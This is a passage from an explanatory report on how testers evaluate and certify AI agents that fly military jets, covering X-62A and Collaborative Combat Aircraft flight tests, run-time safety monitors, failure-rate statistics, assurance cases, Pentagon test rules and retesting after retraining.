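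The system works independently of the agent, so it can protect the jet even if nobody has proved the agent safe. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated all their flight tests as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. This protection also let the Air Force Research Laboratory change an agent and fly it again within hours.

A safety trip ends the engagement before the agent's decision has had its full effect. If an agent dives after its opponent and the safety system takes over near the minimum altitude, testers cannot tell whether the agent would have pulled out in time. If they record the engagement as incomplete and leave it out of the results, they remove evidence of a possible fault.

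In an invented example, an agent flies 40 engagements. It makes no dangerous decision in 32, and a safety trip ends each of the other eight. If testers discard those eight, they have no failures in 32 trials. But if every trip interrupted a dangerous decision, the agent failed in 20% of its engagements. Discarding these eight does more harm than losing eight at random, because they are the ones where the agent came closest to a limit.

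Testers should therefore count every intervention as a finding and report automatic disengagements separately from pilot takeovers. Kohler's statement about the 2023 dogfights covers only the pilots' switch, so it does not show how often, if ever, the automatic system disengaged the agent.

An intervention does not prove that the agent made a bad decision, because the limits may be cautious. Engineers can start a simulator from the moment of the intervention and let the agent continue. If the agent recovers with a good margin, the intervention was probably unnecessary, but if it breaks the limit, they have found a dangerous decision. If the simulator is too inaccurate to tell, the evaluator should still count the intervention as a possible failure.

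Singletary and colleagues tested a run-time monitor on the X-62A, flying 14 test points in five flights. The monitor takes control gradually, partly because abrupt safety interventions can prevent an aircraft from completing its task. In one test, they set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The jet stayed between them, but it bounced gently up and down near a limit while the pilot kept pushing against that limit. The monitor also began to act fairly far above the floor.

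A gradual monitor lets the engagement continue, but it can still hide the agent's faults. Once it starts mixing in its own commands, the aircraft's path no longer shows what the agent would have done alone. Testers need to record the agent's command, the monitor's command and the share of control each had at every moment, because a smooth flight is weak evidence for the agent if the monitor did half the steering.

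*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor on a simulated X-62A, modelled from flight data and flown by a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The monitor kept the simulated jet within its limits. In April 2026 the real X-62A flew with an agent from an outside developer and with new safety rules meant to keep an agent within limits its operators set. Kohler does not report how often those rules intervened.

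### Twenty-seven intercepts

The X-62A's other campaign that month, HAVE HEAT, used a real sensor and a real target. Over eight flights, an agent flew the jet through 27 intercepts of a T-38. The agent also locked onto the target, which people had done in the earlier dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

The flights are good evidence that the agent can use live infrared data to steer a fighter towards another aircraft. Simulation alone could not have shown this. Lockheed Martin also claims that its AI can "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action, but there were too few intercepts to support a strong claim of reliability.

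Suppose that all 27 were successful and independent, and that no other attempt failed. The formula for trials without a failure then gives

upper limit on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) = 10.5%

An agent that fails in one intercept out of ten would still have a 5.8% chance of completing all 27. The limit rises if the assumptions are wrong:

| Assumption about the campaign | Upper limit on the failure rate |
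|---|---|
| 27 independent successes and no failed attempts | 10.5% |
| 27 independent successes in 30 attempts | 24% |
| Eight independent flights, all successful | 31% |

The second row matters because the company gives the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts. The third applies if all the intercepts in one flight would succeed or fail together, for instance because they had the same weather, sensor settings and version of the agent. If there were no failed attempts, the truth probably lies between the first and third rows.

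These limits apply only to intercepts like the ones flown. The tests used one type of target aircraft at one base in one month, and the public accounts do not describe the target's manoeuvres, the starting distances or what counted as a success. An infrared sensor may perform differently against cloud or against a target trying to escape.

### The VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft, while VENOM gives the Air Force a group of more ordinary F-16s for testing agents. 葉 (2026) reports in *美軍 AI 代理自主駕駛 F-16 成功 現役戰機智慧化邁新里程* that ground tests and simulation had been under way since 2024. Flights to check that the modified jets were airworthy began in June 2026, and tests of autonomous control followed in July.

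The July flights showed that the conversion works and that an agent can fly the aircraft. DARPA does not say how many flights there were, how the agent performed or how often pilots took over. Valpiani, by then the DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

The next stage is to fly several of these jets together. Testers could then look for faults that cannot appear with only one aircraft, such as two agents turning towards the same airspace.

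### Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercises

The Air Force has moved its uncrewed jets quickly from single flights to exercises. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that Hivemind first flew the YFQ-44A in February 2026 and completed all the required test points. By April, the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the jets in combat, was running an exercise with them at Edwards. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes the exercise as a way to involve operators earlier than usual.

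The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) reports that the unit took YFQ-44As to the Nevada base in July. ("ACE" here stands for Agile Combat Employment, the practice of operating from dispersed bases, not DARPA's programme.) According to MeriTalk, the jets flew multiple sorties, operated with crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios. The Air Force's operational test centre observed the exercise under a new process meant to provide data much earlier than normal for decisions on fielding.

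Later tests added control by a fighter pilot and flight in formation. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes how a pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions from the cockpit of another jet. In *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, Stassis (2026) reports that the two-aircraft flight under Hivemind in October was the first in which these uncrewed jets flew in formation. Hodges, in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, describes a similar test in which an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58A drones in a combat training scenario.

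The missile firings of July and November 2026 used digital targets over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Before the firings, the YFQ-42A had flown with inert missiles attached. A firing of this kind can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely, but not that the aircraft's own sensors could have found a real target or that the missile would have hit one.

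Each of these demonstrations shows that the aircraft did something at least once. To measure how well an aircraft performs, testers must define success before the flights, count every attempt and report the failures and interventions. The Air Force may have such figures from Creech or the formation flights, but the public accounts do not include them.

The largest test so far is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida in December 2026. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to take part. The drones are due to join older and newer crewed fighters in a simulated offensive. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, expects to learn whether pilots trust the aircraft and whether practical things work, such as the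 radio and the button for designating a target. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it will release only limited details afterwards.

### How to use scarce flights

A single flight can reveal errors in a simulator that no number of simulated fights would. The jet may respond later than the simulator predicted, or a sensor may lose a target that the simulated sensor kept. Flight also tests the connections between components that different teams built, and lets pilots feel a manoeuvre that looked harmless on a screen.

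Showing that failures are rare takes far more flying. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1%, testers would need 299 independent successes in a row. HAVE HEAT flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, and at that rate 299 would take 89 flights. A limit of 0.1% would take 888 flights, all with the same version of the agent. The YFQ-42A's new autopilot had flown only about 43 sorties when its weight calculation caused a crash. Even if every earlier sortie had gone perfectly, the upper limit on its failure rate would still have been almost 7%.

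Researchers also compete for flight time. The organisers of an August 2026 research symposium on the X-62A wanted to identify three research scenarios for the 2027 and 2028 financial years and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

Some situations are impractical or too dangerous to fly. Testers cannot fire live missiles at a crewed jet to see whether an agent evades them, and they can rarely fly against an enemy's actual aircraft. *The limit does not exist* (Conrad, 2026) describes Virtual Black Flag, a March 2026 exercise that used simulators for operational tests that live flight could not accomplish. Testers can improve such simulations by checking some parts against flight data, such as the aircraft's response to a hard turn, but they still need separate evidence for the model of the enemy missile.

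Evaluators should therefore choose flights for what they can reveal about the simulator and the agent's weak points. Good candidates are manoeuvres that no pilot flew when engineers built the aircraft model, and pairs of situations on either side of a boundary where the agent's decision changes. Evaluators can fly the dangerous ones against a simulated opponent, with a false ground level set thousands of feet up. Before each flight, they should write down the path, closest approach and decision that the simulator predicts, and how large a difference would count as a failed prediction. They should also repeat a few engagements without changing the agent, to see how much the results vary between flights.

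## Deciding on release and testing again after changes

Before a squadron can use the agent, someone has to approve it in writing. By then the evaluator has coverage tables, failure searches, results against held-out opponents and a few dozen flights. A safety argument, or assurance case, organises this evidence to support the decision. It starts with one claim about the aircraft in a stated use, divides it into smaller claims that a test could refute, and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends such arguments, in which the evidence can include mathematical proofs as well as test results.

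Here is part of an invented argument for two uncrewed aircraft that intercept a target together:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The two aircraft stay 1,000 feet apart | 2,995 simulated missions without a failure | no missions with a third friendly aircraft |
| The agent never fires at a target labelled friendly | proof for the policy network | the label may be wrong |
| The recogniser labels friendly aircraft correctly | test on a withheld sensor and season | no images against cloud |
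| The simulator predicts the aircraft's path | replay of 12 flights | no flight data at negative g |

Each weak point has to lead to a further test, a limit on use or a named person accepting the risk. Without more tests, this release might allow two aircraft to fly in clear sky but not allow a third to join them.

The claims also depend on one another. If the simulator predicts the aircraft's path incorrectly, the 2,995 missions are poor evidence of separation. Confidence that all the claims are true also falls as their number grows. If each of the four rests on a test with a 5% chance of giving a falsely good result, the chance that at least one test does so could be as high as 20%.

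An independent reviewer, whose pay and schedule do not depend on the release, then tries to find flaws in the argument for it. The reviewer first checks that every result came from the exact set of weights proposed for release, then asks what result would have refuted each claim and whether anybody looked for it. The reviewer also runs some tests that the developers did not choose.

Faults that the developers could not fix go on a list kept with the aircraft. Each entry should state when the fault occurs, what the aircraft does, what the pilot or commander has to avoid, and who accepted the risk.

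An agent can be released for only some of the tasks it can do. The department's guidebook also recommends certifying one task at a time, and Porter and colleagues propose treating an agent like a medical resident. The agent trains in every task, but testers first certify it only for the least risky one, under supervision. While it does that task, it records what it would have done in the riskier ones. Like prediction scores for a cloned policy, these recordings can reveal a bad choice, but not whether a long series of good-looking choices would end well.

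### What the rules require

Operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can carry out a mission with the system in conditions close to combat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for AI-enabled systems. Testers must hold back an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data. This set must include conditions absent from training and should allow for faulty inputs. The test strategy must describe each data set and model in writing, including their limitations. Before fielding, the programme manager must also set criteria for when the system has to be tested again.

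The manual then excludes reinforcement learning. It concentrates on supervised learning as the most mature area and states that it will be updated once test procedures for the other methods mature. No update appears to be public. The manual therefore covers the recogniser that labels a target, and arguably a cloned policy, because behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning. It does not cover a policy that learned the same manoeuvres by reinforcement learning, although the department's general rules on operational testing still apply to the aircraft.

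The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is advice to government test teams, and it too leaves fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. The Department of War's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* still listed it as available guidance in February 2026. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since 2025.) The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers these policies because it applies whether learning or hand-written rules produce the decisions, but it is also advice.

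The Department of Defense's binding *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless the weapon meets specific exemptions. It also requires new testing of changes made after initial operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse.

That text dates from January 2023 and is under revision, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the order as part of a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. The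 deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so evaluators still have to work from the 2023 text.

The revision could change who needs a review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to count the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a new version of an aircraft's mission software might count as a change to a weapon even if the aircraft itself stayed the same.

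Civil aviation bodies have also begun with the easier methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on supervised and unsupervised learning in March 2024, and in November 2025 it opened its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, whose first issue is intended for supervised models that stop learning before they fly. The proposed rules and the draft standard were both still changing, so anyone citing them should check their current status. The European agency has no authority over military aircraft, but an air force can use its approach of tracing each requirement through the data and the trained model to the software on board.

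### Who gets to see the data

An evaluator can't check recordings, rewards or weights that the supplier keeps secret. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary restrictions had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for their testers. Testers may not even know that a system contains AI. When the Pentagon's AI centre asked programmes that used AI to identify themselves, none replied, though the centre itself had counted several hundred.

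The manual addresses this through the contract. Test organisations are to work with the programme manager to get access to the training data, the network's structure and trained weights, and the training settings, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own results. This includes access to the developer's computing environment, so a supplier worried about trade secrets could let testers work on the supplier's machines instead of handing over copies. Access is best negotiated before the award, while the supplier still wants the contract.

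Without access to the training data, reward function and network, testers can still run adaptive stress testing, which needs only a program that runs repeatably, and flights against held-out opponents, which need only the finished agent. But they cannot compare the training data with the operating conditions, rank sample fights by reward or prove anything about the network. A safety argument should name these missing checks as weak points, even if the supplier says it did them, because that claim is untested.

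The Air Force has made access more important by buying the software separately from the aircraft, which it describes as "software sold separately" (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). The service has two aircraft designs, and it selected six companies for mission autonomy software (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*).

This lets the government replace a supplier whose software is poor or whose terms are unreasonable. It also splits the evidence between companies. One has the policy's training data, another knows how the aircraft responds, and a fault may come from how the policy and the aircraft interact. The government therefore needs rights to both companies' records, and to a simulator that runs both products together.

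It also needs the capacity to test combinations. If all six packages could fly on both aircraft, there would be 12 pairings. Suppose each company updates its software four times a year and each aircraft changes twice. A software update affects two pairings and an aircraft change affects six, so testers would face

(6 × 4 × 2) + (2 × 2 × 6) = 72

retests a year, even if a common interface standard makes the parts easy to connect.

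Teams can do some of the testing on stand-in aircraft. The autonomous systems guidebook suggests moving software from simulation to small drones, then to a fighter such as the X-62A, and only then to the aircraft it will serve on. It also warns that a stand-in may differ too much from the final aircraft for the results to apply to it.

### Why retraining can undo earlier evidence

All of a network's tactics share the same weights, so a change that improves head-on fights can also alter what the agent does when an enemy is behind it. Even training with a new random seed changes the policy, and the manual tells testers to expect different models from the same training inputs.

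In a hypothetical example, developers retrain a policy to do better in head-on fights. The old and new versions then fly the same 2,000 simulated engagements, with identical starting positions and disturbances. A version succeeds in an engagement if it wins and stays at least 1,000 feet from friendly aircraft.

| Scenario | Engagements | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on start | 1,000 | 70% | 80% |
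| Side-on start | 600 | 70% | 75% |
| Opponent starts behind | 300 | 50% | 55% |
| Friendly aircraft crosses the fight | 100 | 80% | 62% |
| All | 2,000 | 67.5% | 73.9% |

The average rises by more than six points, so anyone who looked only at the bottom row would release the new version. The fourth scenario is too small a part of the test to change the average much. If the new version had failed all 100 engagements in that scenario, its average would still have been 70.8%.

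Because both versions flew the same engagements, testers can compare them one by one. Suppose that in the fourth scenario the new version failed 22 engagements that the old one passed, and passed four that the old one failed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur about 0.03% of the time. The testers should then watch the 22 new failures. Lost fights might be acceptable given the gains elsewhere, but near misses with friendly aircraft are subject to the separate limit on dangerous decisions, and no improvement in the average can offset them.

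In a test with many scenarios, chance alone can make one or two look worse, so testers should rerun those scenarios with new engagements before they reject a version.

If the decline is real, the developers can leave the old policy in charge whenever a friendly aircraft is near, but then they also have to test the handover between the two policies. They can instead forbid the new version in mixed formations. Or they can retrain again with more crossing aircraft, which produces a third version that has to fly all 2,000 engagements and some new ones that the developers did not use to guide the retraining.

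Porter and colleagues add that optimising a system heavily for one task can make it harder to upgrade or transfer to a related one. They recommend testing for this as well as for performance. Retraining the agent once as a trial before release, on a task it will probably need later, would give some warning of this problem.

### What to test again

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, concludes that testers must evaluate a retrained model under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones. The type of change determines which other tests they need to repeat.

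| What changed | Evidence that no longer counts | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | every result from the model trained on it | checks on the new data; all simulated scenarios; withheld places, sensors or pilots |
| Reward | every result from the policy | ranking of sample fights; held-out opponents; a new search for failures and loopholes |
| Network, seed or training settings | every result from the model, including proofs | all simulated scenarios; proofs; timing on the aircraft's computer |
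| Interface: inputs, units, decision rate or delay | any result that depended on the old signals | ground checks of messages and timing; delay tests; all simulated scenarios; a short flight |
| Aircraft: weight, weapons, flight software or airframe | flight results and simulator validation | replay of new flights; one-parameter tests; handovers; flights that start with basic control |

In the first three rows, the network has new weights and so counts as a new policy, no matter how few examples or lines of code the developers changed. A network compressed to fit a smaller computer also counts as new, and the manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression. After the weights change, testers should run the simulated tests and then fly a few of the scenarios where the old and new versions behave most differently.

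Some earlier test evidence still applies after a change. If only the policy changed, the simulator is as accurate as before, but engineers must check that the new policy doesn't fly manoeuvres outside the simulator's validated range. The held-out opponents remain useful as long as nobody has trained against them. The count of failure-free flights restarts at zero, although the earlier flights may still show that the sensor and controls work.

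The manual requires test organisations to support a way to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode if a fielded system misbehaves. An earlier policy may never have flown with the current interface, so the fallback version needs retesting whenever the rest of the aircraft changes.

Identical software can fail in every aircraft at once, so an air force should first install an update on a few of them and wait. Those aircraft must record what the policy received and did for the air force to learn anything from the wait. The National Academies study says that the design of the aircraft and its sensors has to include this requirement early. It also warns that bases near a conflict may lack the bandwidth to send recordings home, in which case units would have to retrain and retest in the field under poor conditions. A short, automated retest would be most valuable there, but people would also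 be most tempted to skip it.

### The dispute over speed

In June 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for both of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft designs, months ahead of schedule. According to D'Urso, the service said both had already met its mission requirements. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* reports that the competition over the autonomy software continued. The first Fury built at Anduril's Ohio factory left the line by the end of July (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). By September, the service wanted at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

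After the YFQ-42A crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, argued for speed. In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, he said the response supported the decision to accept "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The reasoning is that an uncrewed prototype can crash without killing a pilot, and a fault found that way will not first appear in combat. Having two suppliers also helped, because an exercise with the other design went ahead that same week.

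The argument is sound for faults that testing reveals, such as the wrong weight calculation that caused an obvious crash. But a policy that treats friendly aircraft badly in one rare arrangement might fly for years before that arrangement occurs, and the operational risk is then as high as ever. Exercises with flexible goals don't resolve this problem either. The autonomous systems guidebook describes experimentation as a way to discover unknowns, with success criteria that may change along the way, and separates it from certification.

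Flying hours may also be scarce once the aircraft enter service. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) reports that the Air Force plans to train with them mostly in simulation, so the aircraft would fly less. Flying less would reduce maintenance but leave fewer chances to notice a fault in peacetime. The brief suggests that Congress consider whether the Air Force has planned adequately for testing the aircraft in large numbers.

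Auditors question whether starting early saves time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, examined programmes on a pathway meant to deliver prototypes or equipment within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 entered it with immature technologies. Of eight still on the pathway, seven had technologies that needed more development. GAO recommended that such programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, but it had also agreed with many earlier GAO recommendations without fully carrying them out. The July 2026 report does not separately assess Collaborative Combat Aircraft or measure the quality of learned tactics, so it offers only a warning from similar programmes.

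Test specialists value speed as well as caution. Porter and colleagues argue that testers can't wait for perfect methods because purchases will not slow down in the meantime. The National Academies study calls for faster cycles of training and testing than the Air Force's traditional process allows. It criticised the service for having no standard, repeatable way in 2023 to test and maintain AI in its major programmes. One speaker told the study's committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

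The Pentagon has since reduced the staff who could supply such a method. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He described the functions being removed as redundant. The services' own test organisations fly the tests, but the office oversees them and approves exceptions for the programmes on its oversight list. It also wrote the manual that still lacks procedures for reinforcement learning. No public evidence shows that the cuts have delayed those procedures, but fewer people are now available to write them. Beyond the test office, GAO found in 2026 that most programmes reported problems with their acquisition workforce and were not replacing staff who left.

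Much of the dispute eases if the Air Force decides on the aircraft and the behaviour separately. It can buy airframes while the evidence on tactics is still thin, provided that it releases each behaviour only when its safety argument is complete. Early aircraft could then fly simple tasks under close supervision. The exception is hardware that limits every later policy, such as the sensor's field of view, the computer's speed and the data recorder. Testers need to settle those before the manufacturer delivers hundreds of aircraft, because a software update can't change them.
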